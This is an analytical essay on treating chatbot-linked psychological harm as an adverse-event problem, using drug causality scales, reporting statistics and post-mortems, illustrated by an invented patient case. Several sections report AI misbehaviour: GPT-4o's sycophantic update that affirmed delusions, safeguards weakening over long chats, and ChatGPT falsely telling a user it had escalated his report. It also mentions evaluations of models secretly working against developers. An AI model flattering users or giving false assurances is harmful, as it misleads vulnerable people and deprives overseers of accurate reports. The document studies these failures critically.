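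A drug can't be rated a "certain" cause of an event unless the event is a specific medical disorder or a recognised drug effect, even if the event returns when the patient takes the drug again. Severe allergic shock right after a second dose of penicillin can qualify, but a delusion can't, however closely it follows the chatbot's replies.

Stopping and resuming are the most informative parts of an assessment, but both are hard to use in Nora's case. Her chatbot use stopped when she went into hospital without her phone. But her doctors presumably gave her antipsychotic medication at about the same time, and she began sleeping on a ward instead of staying up with a screen. If she gets better, any of these changes could be the reason. Asking her to resume the nightly conversations to see whether the delusion returns would be unethical.

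Ms. A, the patient whose chatbot affirmed that she could reach her dead brother, resumed chatbot use on her own and relapsed. An assessor could not count this as a clean test of whether the chatbot was the cause, because too much else had changed by then, including the model and her medication.

The Naranjo scale, published by Naranjo and colleagues in 1981, replaces this overall judgement with ten questions and a score. According to LiverTox, a US government reference work on drugs and the liver, a total of 9 or more means that the drug definitely caused the reaction, 5 to 8 that it probably did, 1 to 4 that it possibly did, and 0 or less that the link is doubtful. Nora's score depends on three questions: whether the event came after she started using the product, whether something else could have caused it on its own, and whether a qualified person observed it. The other seven, which cover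 matters such as toxic levels in the blood, a trial with a placebo, and earlier conclusive reports, score zero for her. The published chatbot cases do not count as earlier conclusive reports because they are not conclusive.

| What her doctors learn | Timing | Other causes | Observed | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | +2 | 0 | +1 | 3 | Possible |
| No other cause, after a full search | +2 | +2 | +1 | 5 | Probable |
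| Another cause that could have been enough | +2 | −1 | +1 | 2 | Possible |
| The delusion began before she used the chatbot | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | Doubtful |

The chatbot is the same in every row. The score varies between "doubtful" and "probable" depending on what Nora's doctors find out about her, so a developer that has only the transcript could not complete the assessment. The score also can't reach "definite", because without resumed use, a placebo or a blood test, someone with no earlier reaction can score at most 8.

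Under the scale's instructions, a risk factor does not count as an alternative cause, so a family history of psychosis would not lower the score in Nora's case. In the lawsuits, OpenAI has argued that Adam Raine had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. An assessor would have to decide whether those thoughts were a risk factor that made him more susceptible to what the chatbot wrote, or an alternative cause that could have led to his death on its own. The scale includes no guidance on how to decide.

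Assessors don't always agree, either. *Comparison of agreement and rational uses of the WHO and Naranjo* (2015) applied both methods to 200 reports at an Indian hospital. The two methods gave the same result in 176 cases (88%), and neither rated any case as certain. But the same two pharmacologists applied both methods and settled their differences by discussion, so the 88% doesn't show how often independent assessors would agree. In a Spanish study of 225 suspected liver injuries, summarised by LiverTox, two reviewers using the Naranjo scale agreed in only 45% of cases. Agreement seems unlikely to be higher in psychiatric cases, which have no laboratory test. UMC warns that an assessment cannot prove a connection or measure how much a drug contributed, so neither method can tell a court how much of a death to attribute to a chatbot.

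### When the illness comes first

A case scores two points on the Naranjo scale if the symptoms appeared after the person took the drug, but for chatbots, timing may be the least trustworthy evidence. Psychosis often starts gradually, with poor sleep, suspicion and withdrawal from friends. Someone in that state may open a chatbot at four in the morning because nobody else is available. The conversations then begin after the illness but before the diagnosis, so the record looks the same as if the chatbot had caused the psychosis. Suicidal people may likewise seek out a chatbot because they are already in despair.

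Drug safety researchers call the same problem "confounding by indication". Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, give the example of diabetes, which raises the risk of pancreatitis. Reports of pancreatitis will therefore mention diabetes drugs whether or not the drugs cause it. Analysts can reduce the problem by comparing one diabetes drug with another. Comparing chatbot versions also helps, as long as similar people use each version. If lonely users prefer the warmest model and stay with it, that model will collect more reports of distress even if it causes none of the distress.

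Doctors record why they prescribe a drug, but nobody records why a person opens a chatbot. The transcript can partly make up for this. If Nora mentions the coded messages on her first night, before the chatbot has replied, the belief came first. If she writes about work for two weeks and first mentions the train after a reply about hidden patterns, the case against the chatbot is stronger. Early symptoms could also lead to heavier use, which then makes the symptoms worse. Both schemes can classify such a case, but usually only as "possible".

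### Finding a signal

Suppose a public body has collected 10,000 reports about one developer's chatbot. These numbers are invented.

| | Reports of delusions | Reports of other problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version A | 60 | 1,940 | 2,000 |
| All other versions | 80 | 7,920 | 8,000 |

Delusions make up 3% of the reports on version A and 1% of the reports on the others. The usual measure, the reporting odds ratio, divides the odds in the first row by the odds in the second:

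(60 / 1,940) ÷ (80 / 7,920) ≈ 3.1

Small counts vary by chance, so analysts also calculate a 95% interval. They take the natural logarithm of the ratio, add and subtract 1.96 × √(1/60 + 1/1,940 + 1/80 + 1/7,920), and convert the results back. The interval runs from about 2.2 to 4.3. Cutroneo and colleagues describe a common rule that a combination deserves attention if the lower end of the interval is above 1 and there are at least three reports. Version A easily meets both conditions.

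Suppose that a television programme about version A prompted 30 of the 60 reports. Without them, the ratio falls to about 1.5, with an interval from 1.003 to about 2.3. Version A still passes, but one report fewer would make it fail. *Adverse events of hepatic anti-fibrotic agents*, a study of liver drugs, also requires the ratio to be above 2. Under that stricter test, version A would no longer count as a signal.

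The 30 reports should not be discarded as false, since a programme can prompt people to report something that really happened to them. They distort the ratio because the programme focused on one version. If publicity had doubled the delusion reports for every version, the ratio would have stayed at 3.1.

The ratio can also fall for reasons unrelated to delusions. If a billing error prompts 2,000 complaints about version A, its reports of other problems rise from 1,940 to 3,940 and the ratio drops to 1.5, even though the number of deluded users hasn't changed. A body that collects chatbot reports should therefore exclude billing complaints from the table.

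Analysts who test many combinations will also find signals that are due to chance. With 50 versions and 20 kinds of harm, there are 1,000 ratios to check, and about 25 would pass the lower-bound test even if every version were equally safe. Each result needs a clinical reading of the underlying reports before anyone acts on it. For a series of cases, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses criteria that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out in 1965, including whether more exposure goes with more harm, according to its *Clinical assessment*.

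Even if the signal holds up, the regulator rarely takes a product off the market and usually chooses a milder step, according to MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance*. For version A, that step might be a limit on session length or a notice to users and families.

### Missing reports and missing users

A ratio of 3.1 describes only the people who filed reports, so it does not mean that version A triples anyone's risk of delusions. Most people who suffer a side effect never report it. Hazell's systematic review of 37 studies from 12 countries found a median under-reporting rate of 94%, according to *Why are there deadly drugs?*. Even life-threatening reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a condition in which the skin peels away, where only 4% of 674 episodes reached the national monitoring programme. Reporting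 rates vary, however, and an Australian hospital reported about 72% of 81 cases of severe skin reactions.

Patients report far more drug-related problems when asked directly. *Medication Monitoring in a Nurse-Led Respiratory Outpatient Clinic* cites a clinical trial in which patients volunteered between 1.5% and 5.1% of these problems to doctors, but reported between 29% and 49% when given a questionnaire about specific side effects. It also cites a survey of 2,028 British adults in which only 9% knew how to report a side effect. Reporting of chatbot harms could easily be lower still, since psychiatric staff seldom ask about chatbots and a deluded user may see nothing to report.

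If 6% of cases led to a report, the 60 reports on version A would represent 1,000 people. If 1% did, they would represent 6,000. Calculating a rate from either figure also requires the number of users. Suppose 60 million people used version A and 20 million used the other versions. Version A would then have one report of delusions per million users, compared with four per million for the others. Its alarming ratio would be high only because its users complained less about everything else.

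Chatbot developers could measure use of their products better than drug companies, which know how many packets they sold but not always who took the tablets. A developer can count the users of each version and the hours they spent with it. If it published those counts, outsiders could calculate reports per million users, but not how often harm occurs, because the share of cases that people report would remain unknown and might differ between versions.

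Publicity changes how many side effects are reported, sometimes greatly. In 2017 New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine, which the authorities described as pharmaceutically identical to the earlier products. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) counted the reports that followed. The national centre received an average of 6 reports a month before any news coverage, about 25 a month when there were newspaper stories, and about 79 a month during four months with television stories. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television stories mentioned, rose from 0.4 a month to 24.

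MacKrill and colleagues attribute much of the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a side effect notice or develop it. They cannot rule out that the coverage also prompted people to report problems they already had. France had a larger episode in 2017, when the thyroid drug Levothyrox was reformulated amid heavy coverage. Patients sent in about 32,000 reports, 42% of the country's total for the year, and one research group found no pharmacological explanation for the surge, according to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*.

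*Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* points out that lawsuits can also distort reporting, and most of what the public knows about chatbot harm comes from lawsuits and the news. John Torous, a psychiatrist who treats psychosis in Boston, told the Harvard Gazette that he expected a wave of patients after reading about "AI psychosis", but it never came (*What to make of 'AI psychosis'?*, 2026). One clinic can easily miss a rare problem, so his experience is stronger evidence that cases are not widespread than that they don't occur.

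### Two psychiatric warnings

The FDA has put its strongest warning on several widely used drugs because of suicidal thoughts or other psychiatric harm. The warnings on antidepressants and varenicline had very different histories.

In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents on antidepressants. Depression itself causes suicidal thoughts, so individual reports could not have shown how much the drugs added to the risk. The FDA relied on 24 short placebo-controlled trials with more than 4,400 young patients. About 4% of those on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on a placebo. No one in the trials died by suicide.

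Since then, researchers have mostly disputed the warning's effects. Using records from 11 US health plans, Christine Lu and colleagues estimated in the BMJ in 2014 that antidepressant use among adolescents fell by 31% by the second year after the warnings, while poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which they used as a proxy for suicide attempts, rose by about 22%. Deaths by suicide did not change. Catherine Barber and colleagues replied that such poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts and that other data on self-harm showed no comparable rise. The drop in treatment is easier to establish than its effect on patients. Still, a true warning may have kept some young people from taking a drug that would have helped them, and a warning about chatbots could likewise deter users who have found them helpful.

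Varenicline helps people stop smoking. The FDA added a boxed warning in 2009 after reports of depression, hostility and suicidal behaviour among people taking it. But smokers have more mental illness than other people, and quitting can itself cause low mood and irritability, so such reports would have come in even if the drug were harmless. The FDA also required a trial large enough to show whether varenicline was causing these problems. Robert Anthenelli and colleagues published that trial, EAGLES, in The Lancet in 2016. It randomly assigned more than 8,000 smokers, about half of whom had a psychiatric history, to varenicline, another drug called bupropion, a nicotine patch or a placebo.

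Among smokers without a psychiatric history, 1.3% of those on varenicline had a psychiatric event serious enough to count, compared with 2.4% of those on the placebo. Among smokers with a history, the figures were 6.5% and 4.9%, a gap that chance could explain. The difference between the two groups of smokers was much larger, with more events among those with a psychiatric history whether they took varenicline or the placebo. This pattern can make a product appear harmful when its users were already unwell. The FDA removed the boxed warning in December 2016, seven years after imposing it.

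In both cases randomisation provided a comparison group of equally ill people who did not get the drug, which reports could not. The same design would work for chatbots, though rare harms need enormous trials. To distinguish one psychiatric admission per 10,000 users from two, with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group. No drug company would run a trial of that size, but a chatbot developer with a billion users could quickly assign half a million of them to two versions. The developer does not have the count of admissions, however, and would need users' consent to link their accounts to hospital records. It also could not ethically give anyone a version it already believed to be more dangerous.

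### Treating chatbot harms as adverse events

Several groups want this kind of system to cover chatbot harms. Wei and Heim note that the US National AI Advisory Committee recommended "adverse event reporting" for AI in 2023. They suggest MedWatch, the FDA's reporting programme, as a model because it is one main system with different forms for different kinds of reporter. That would suit chatbots, since Nora's sister and her psychiatrist could not fill in the same form.

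The most developed psychiatric proposal is a preprint, *Digital Adverse Events*. It defines these events as unintended negative outcomes "temporally associated with" the use of digital systems, particularly conversational AI. The outcomes can be cognitive, emotional, behavioural, relational or psychopathological, so the definition covers dependence and social withdrawal as well as psychosis. *Digital Adverse Events* would classify each case along five axes: the kind of problem, the presumed mechanism, the severity, the user's vulnerability and the features of the system. It calls the monitoring of these events "digital psychopathovigilance". Like drug reporting, it deliberately records events without assuming that the product caused them. The second axis is in some tension with this approach, because an assessor who records a presumed mechanism has already begun to explain the event.

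If every minor upset after a chatbot conversation is reportable, a broad definition could also make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones. The US drug rule addresses this by requiring fast reports only for events that are both serious and unexpected. A chatbot scheme could do the same without narrowing its definition.

Reporters also need shared terms. Chereches (2026), in *Over-Defined, Under-Operationalized*, counts six competing accounts of "AI psychosis" in less than three years and finds none of them adequate for screening or diagnosis. In drug reports, the FDA codes each event with terms from a standard medical dictionary and records the suspected product separately. A chatbot report could likewise list "delusion" as the event and the chatbot as the suspected product, so reporters would not have to decide whether AI psychosis exists before filing.

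The groundwork is further along for clinical trials. *Identifying, Monitoring, and Reporting Adverse Events in Digital Mental Health* (Gomez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) presents minimum standards for British researchers and developers who test digital mental health products. The standards don't cover Nora's case, because she was using a general-purpose chatbot outside a trial.

Alexandre Hudon, a Montreal psychiatrist who worked on the review of media reports, compares the present stage to the thalidomide case, in which a sedative's harm to unborn children led to modern pharmacovigilance. In Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health*, he points out that reports of birth defects came before formal studies confirmed the link, and he calls for systematic monitoring of adverse events. The comparison supports collecting reports early, but reports about chatbots may take longer to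 yield an answer, because thalidomide caused limb defects so rare that a few doctors could notice the pattern, and there is no equally distinctive injury from a chatbot.

The obvious objection to all these proposals is that a chatbot has no fixed dose or composition. Every tablet in a packet contains the same amount of the same substance, but two people who use the same model on the same evening receive different text, partly because they typed different things. The fields required in a US drug report show how much this matters.

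| Field in a drug report | Closest equivalent for a chatbot | What it fails to capture |
|---|---|---|
| Dose and frequency | Hours and messages per day | Whether the messages were about cooking or about being followed |
| Lot number | Model version, with its settings and any stored memory | Differences between the replies that two users received |
| Dates of use | Account log | Use of other accounts or other companies' chatbots |
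| Reason for use | Early messages, or the user's own account | Illness that the user had not recognised |
| Whether the event eased after stopping and returned on resuming | Account log and clinical notes | The effect of treatment that began when use stopped |

The objection is strongest for dose. The number of messages does not measure dose the way milligrams do for a drug, because one reply could harm a person and ten thousand could have no effect. Analysts could still check whether reports of delusions are more common among people who use a chatbot for many hours, but they would have to look at what the conversations were about before treating hours as a dose.

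It is weaker for composition, because drugs change too. The formula of Eltroxin, a thyroid drug sold in Israel since 1981, changed in February 2011. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* reports that patients fell ill with hormonal imbalances, but their doctors did not connect the illness to the new formula because they did not know about it. Similar changes in Denmark in 2006 and New Zealand in 2007 had already led to hundreds of reports, and the company had not properly informed the Israeli health ministry. Regulators did not conclude that a drug with a changing formula could not be monitored. The problem was that doctors had no way of knowing which formula their patients were taking, and chatbot users are in the same position whenever a developer updates the model without telling them.

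Nora's chatbot changed twice in six weeks, so her report would list three versions as possible causes. When a patient has taken several drugs, assessors usually apply the Naranjo scale to each drug separately and treat the one that scores highest as the most likely cause. They could score each chatbot version the same way, and the result would probably depend mostly on timing. A version introduced in the fifth week could not have started a belief that Nora already held in the third, although it could have made the belief harder to give up.

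## Post-mortems: explaining what went wrong

An assessor could rate the chatbot as at most a "probable" cause of Nora's psychosis. Even without a firmer answer, the developer may be able to find out from its own models, logs and test results why the chatbot affirmed her belief and why nobody stepped in. Software companies report such findings in a post-mortem. OpenAI published something close to one in May 2025, after an update caused GPT-4o to flatter its users.

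### How a blameless post-mortem works

A post-mortem records what happened and when, how many people it affected, what caused it, why the usual checks missed it, and what the company will change. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of its guide to running large online services, advises teams to decide in advance which events require one. Common triggers include lost data, a long outage, a release that an engineer had to withdraw, and a monitoring failure, which usually means that a person found the problem before any alarm went off. The list doesn't include a user's illness, but Nora's case would still qualify as a monitoring failure because her sister was the one who noticed.

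In a blameless post-mortem, the writers assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. Google traces the practice to healthcare and aviation, where mistakes can be fatal, and warns that staff who fear punishment will keep problems to themselves. The same assumption should cover users. A developer can't choose who uses its chatbot or when, so it should treat a user's lack of sleep or earlier illness as circumstances the product must be designed to handle.

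In a companion chapter with the same title, Google examines one of its own accidents. Engineers were retiring a rack of servers, and an automatic program fetched a list of the machines and wiped their disks. A later step failed, so they ran the program again. This time the list was empty because the machines were already gone, and the software treated an empty list as "no restriction". Within minutes it had erased every Google machine of that type worldwide. Users noticed little because other data centres took over.

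A good post-mortem explains why the software treated an empty list as permission to wipe everything, and why nothing limited how many machines it could wipe at once, rather than blaming whoever ran the program twice. Google's engineers spent several weeks adding checks, and the company credits those checks with making a similar failure three years later much less damaging. This is one case, told by a company that promotes post-mortems, but it shows how they are supposed to work.

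Google also says that each action in the write-up should have one owner, a priority and an end state that somebody can verify, so "improve" and "make better" are too vague. The write-up should quantify the impact, at least roughly, because a team that cannot measure a problem cannot tell whether it has fixed it. In a teaching example from a conference talk (Medrano Llama, 2022), a 66-minute search outage results in an estimated 1.21 billion lost queries.

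### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new model praised users too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

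OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short and mainly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. On 2 May, OpenAI published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had called the first post "relatively thin". In a blog entry with the same title as the second post, he wrote that the second post reminded him of a good outage post-mortem, except that the fault was in an AI's personality.

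The fuller account first explains how OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover qualities such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves. For this update, OpenAI combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

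An invented calculation shows how harmless-looking changes can add up to a bad one. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings carry a weight *w* and the main signal carries the rest, the totals are:

Honest: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

Flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The flattering reply scores higher once *w* exceeds one third. If one change raises *w* from 0 to 0.2, the honest reply still leads by 0.74 to 0.66. The same is true of a second change of the same size, tested separately. Together, the two changes raise *w* to 0.4, and the flattering reply leads by 0.72 to 0.68. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and it called its explanation an "early assessment".

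### Why the checks missed it

The update went through four kinds of check before its release.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model feels in conversation | Some testers thought it "slightly off", but nobody flagged sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Mostly misuse by malicious users, with some questions about suicide and health | OpenAI mentions no problem |
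| A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of these measured sycophancy directly, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company also had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just used as a reward. A model trained to win users' approval will tend to get good ratings, whether or not it is good for users. The testers' unease was vaguer but more independent of the training.

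OpenAI launched an update with good metrics even though some testers felt uneasy about it, and later called this "the wrong call". Its post-mortem is properly blameless. It names no employee, explains why the launch looked reasonable at the time, and identifies the missing test. It was also prompt, appearing about three days after the rollback finished.

### Which promises OpenAI kept

The May account ended with a list of improvements, none with a named owner or deadline. Several begin with the kind of verb Google warns about, such as "improve" and "better evaluate", so outsiders can check them only roughly. Most of the evidence comes from four later posts on mental health, dated 4 August, 26 August and 27 October 2025 and 27 February 2026.

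| Promise | Later evidence | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 was less sycophantic | Probably |
| Treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch | New mental health tests joined the standard set in October 2025, but OpenAI has not said that a poor result would stop a release | Partly |
| Let volunteers try some updates early | Not mentioned in the four posts | Unclear |
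| Give more weight to testers' impressions | Not mentioned in the four posts | Unclear |
| Improve automated tests and A/B tests | Harder automated tests by October 2025, no details on A/B tests | Partly |
| Announce updates and explain their known limits | A detailed comparison of the October 2025 version with its predecessor | Yes, for that update |

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) added that the company had changed how it uses feedback, but did not explain how. OpenAI made its clearest progress in October, when it made emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide part of its standard tests for future releases. It published the results in an addendum to the model's system card, which describes the model's safety testing. The change came nearly six months after OpenAI admitted that its work on emotional reliance had not reached the release process.

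OpenAI launched GPT-5 during that gap. On 26 August 2025, the company stated that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. It later tested the mid-August version on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, and the model complied with its guidelines only 27% of the time. The October version scored 92%. The test was deliberately hard, so 27% does not describe everyday use, but the result suggests that the tests behind the August launch were too easy to expose the problem. OpenAI had found roughly the same failing in its own work in May.

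Clinicians who compared the October version with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 39% fewer undesirable replies about severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania. Across all the areas they rated, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. A company that promises to block a launch over bad behaviour must therefore also decide whose judgement counts when experts disagree.

### The missing users

OpenAI's May account is a good explanation of the model's behaviour but contains little about harm. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky actions, but it did not estimate how many people had received dangerous replies or examine what happened to any of them. It also did not report that anyone outside the company had checked its findings.

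Even a rough estimate would have been useful. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If 0.07% of them showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, the share OpenAI later measured, that would be about 350,000 people in a typical week that spring. The number exposed to the update was probably lower, since it was fully live for only about three days and not everyone was using GPT-4o. The 0.07% figure also comes from a later period and an imperfect detector. Still, OpenAI could have started with this estimate and searched those users' conversations for replies that endorsed a delusion or encouraged someone to stop their medication.

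The A/B test offered another way to look for harm. Such tests normally assign users to the old or new version at random, so OpenAI could have checked whether signs of distress became more common among users given the new version. The small number of users might have made the result inconclusive, but it would at least have measured their wellbeing rather than their approval.

The timeline also starts late. Users had alerted OpenAI executives to strange conversations in March 2025, a month before the update. Sophie Rottenberg died in February and Adam Raine on 11 April, both before the release began, so the faulty update cannot explain any part ChatGPT may have played in their deaths.

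The trouble also continued after the rollback. Allan Brooks spent nearly a month around May 2025 convinced by ChatGPT that the fate of the world depended on him. By then OpenAI had restored the version it described as more balanced. Some of the same behaviour seems to have existed both before the faulty update and after its rollback, though readers of the May account could easily conclude that the problem was brief. A post-mortem of harm would have started with the people affected and worked back to the model, so it would have been less likely to stop at one update.

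### Statements after users came to harm

OpenAI's post of 26 August 2025, published the month Adam Raine's parents sued the company, mentions "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. The company disclosed that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows, so ChatGPT might give a crisis line number at first but an answer that breaks its own rules many messages later. It also admitted that its classifier, which automatically blocks dangerous content, sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

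Engineers elsewhere could use both admissions to test their own products. But OpenAI did not describe an actual case or say how many messages it takes for the safeguards to weaken, which versions had the problem, or when the company first knew of it. That date matters most to a post-mortem because it shows whether nobody had noticed the fault or staff knew about it and had not yet repaired it.

Some of the promises that followed were easier to check. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, OpenAI set out plans for the next 120 days and promised parental controls within a month. It introduced them later that September. In August it had also promised to research protection across separate conversations, which led to its safety summaries. According to OpenAI, these summaries improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39% on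 GPT-5.5 Instant.

By early 2026 OpenAI was saying less about individual cases. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asks readers to reserve judgement and let the facts emerge in court. A company facing lawsuits has reason not to write down its own mistakes, but courts are slow, and other developers need to know now what to test.

Character.AI's response to Megan Garcia's lawsuit in October 2024 also focused mainly on new features. It described measures including a pop-up with a crisis line number and a notice after an hour of use, but did not analyse her son's conversations.

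Developers can be much more precise about technical faults. In September 2025 Anthropic explained how three errors in its servers had made Claude's replies worse over several weeks. One error sent requests to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic gave the dates, estimated that the error affected 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour, and found that about 30% of the people using its coding tool had at least one request misdirected. It also explained why its tests had missed the errors. Misdirected requests are far easier to count than people who became ill, because the servers log every request. Dangerous replies are also easier to count than illnesses, but nobody has published the number of users who received a particular kind of dangerous reply.

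The most detailed public examination of a single case came from outside the companies. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analysed more than a million words of Brooks's chats with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag the messages ChatGPT wrote to Brooks. Only OpenAI's logs could show whether anyone at the company saw such a flag at the time.

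Adler also writes that when Brooks realised he had been deluded and tried to report it, ChatGPT told him that it was escalating the conversation for internal review and that his distress had set off a critical moderation flag. Adler calls these false promises. A user who believed them would have stopped looking for the real reporting form, and a post-mortem based only on the reports OpenAI received would have missed the case.

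### Who should investigate

The developer has to do part of the post-mortem, because only the developer can look up the model version, rerun the conversation or read the test results. But it also has the most to lose from the findings, and it lacks the medical facts.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates aircraft crashes, publishes a probable cause and recommends changes, while a separate agency licenses aircraft and enforces the rules. Manufacturers take part because they understand the aircraft, but the board writes the conclusions. A similar board for chatbots could combine the developer's logs with medical records, which no party to these cases now routinely does. It could not examine every user a detector flags, so it might investigate every death that a family or doctor reports, plus a sample of hospital admissions.

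Outside groups already investigate AI incidents, but they mostly look at problems other than psychological harm. *Incident Investigations*, from the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, covers AI agents that behave unexpectedly on the public internet. In July 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, set out which questions outsiders should answer after an agent acts against human intentions, and what access they would need. A similar investigation of a user's breakdown would also require hospital notes and the patient's consent.

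A newer option is to put evaluators inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 that a team with "employee-like access" would check the company's safety practices and "report incidents" (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). Anthropic announced the following month, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had started. The team had six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

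In November, OpenAI named four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks, as quoted or described by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and by the groups themselves, concern the models more than the users.

| Group | Subject at OpenAI | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
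| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether internal tests catch deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks, unpaid |

Manipulation comes closest to psychological harm, but testing for it does not involve finding out what happened to anyone. Amodei's phrase "report incidents" could cover a user's suicide or psychosis, but METR's first report from inside Anthropic was about how much AI speeds up the company's research.

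That report also shows what an embedded investigator might be unable to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which ones rested on withheld evidence. The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* similarly allow OpenAI to request redactions and forbid results on models that only its staff use.

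These limits might be less of a problem in a case like Nora's. The public uses released models, so the ban on reporting about internal ones would hardly matter. Trade secrets are also a weaker obstacle, since OpenAI voluntarily described its reward signals in May 2025.

Restrictions on talking to staff would be more serious. The most revealing evidence about the GPT-4o update was some testers' feeling that it was off, and an outsider could learn of that only by speaking to them or reading their messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with an employee the company has not approved in advance, and that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal chat system. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

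Unlike an aviation board, evaluators who work with a company's permission depend on its goodwill, and the company can also narrow their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced four areas of inquiry. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the work. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had reduced the scope to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI calls a mischaracterisation.

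Gyges goes further and argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check, because its staff have close social ties to AI companies and Anthropic can withdraw its access. Investigators may also have financial ties to these companies. Transluce discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Disclosure lets readers judge the risk, though a bereaved family might reasonably want an investigator with no such ties.

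Outsiders have shown they can study this subject when companies cooperate. In August 2026 Transluce published an evaluation of 77 model variants, based on more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about how real people seek support from their chatbots. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes failed when users brought up suicide through fiction or roleplay. However, the simulated conversations averaged about 20 messages, while Nora's ran to hundreds. Because the users were simulated, the study could find flaws in the models' responses but could not measure harm to people.

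Post-mortems would probably be most workable if the developer and an independent board shared them. The developer would publish an early account of the model's behaviour, as OpenAI did in May 2025, and the board, with a legal right to records, would investigate deaths and a sample of other serious cases. Embedded evaluators could check the developer's counts if their remit included users.

### A post-mortem for Nora's case

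These details are invented, like the rest of the case. The developer releases an update at the start of Nora's third week, when the chatbot begins to affirm her belief about the train. Her conversation is also much longer by then, so either the update or the length could explain the change, and the engineers need to separate the two. They load the conversation as it stood after one week and after three weeks, add the same message about coded signals, and run 600 trials with each version.

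| | After one week of conversation | After three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Version before the update | Affirms in 3 of 600 | Affirms in 18 of 600 |
| Version after the update | Affirms in 6 of 600 | Affirms in 30 of 600 |

Longer conversations make the bad reply five or six times as common with either version. The update may have made things worse, but the rise from 18 to 30 could be chance. The engineers should list conversation length as a contributing cause and the update as a possible one. If they had only withdrawn the update, as OpenAI did in April 2025, most of the problem would have remained.

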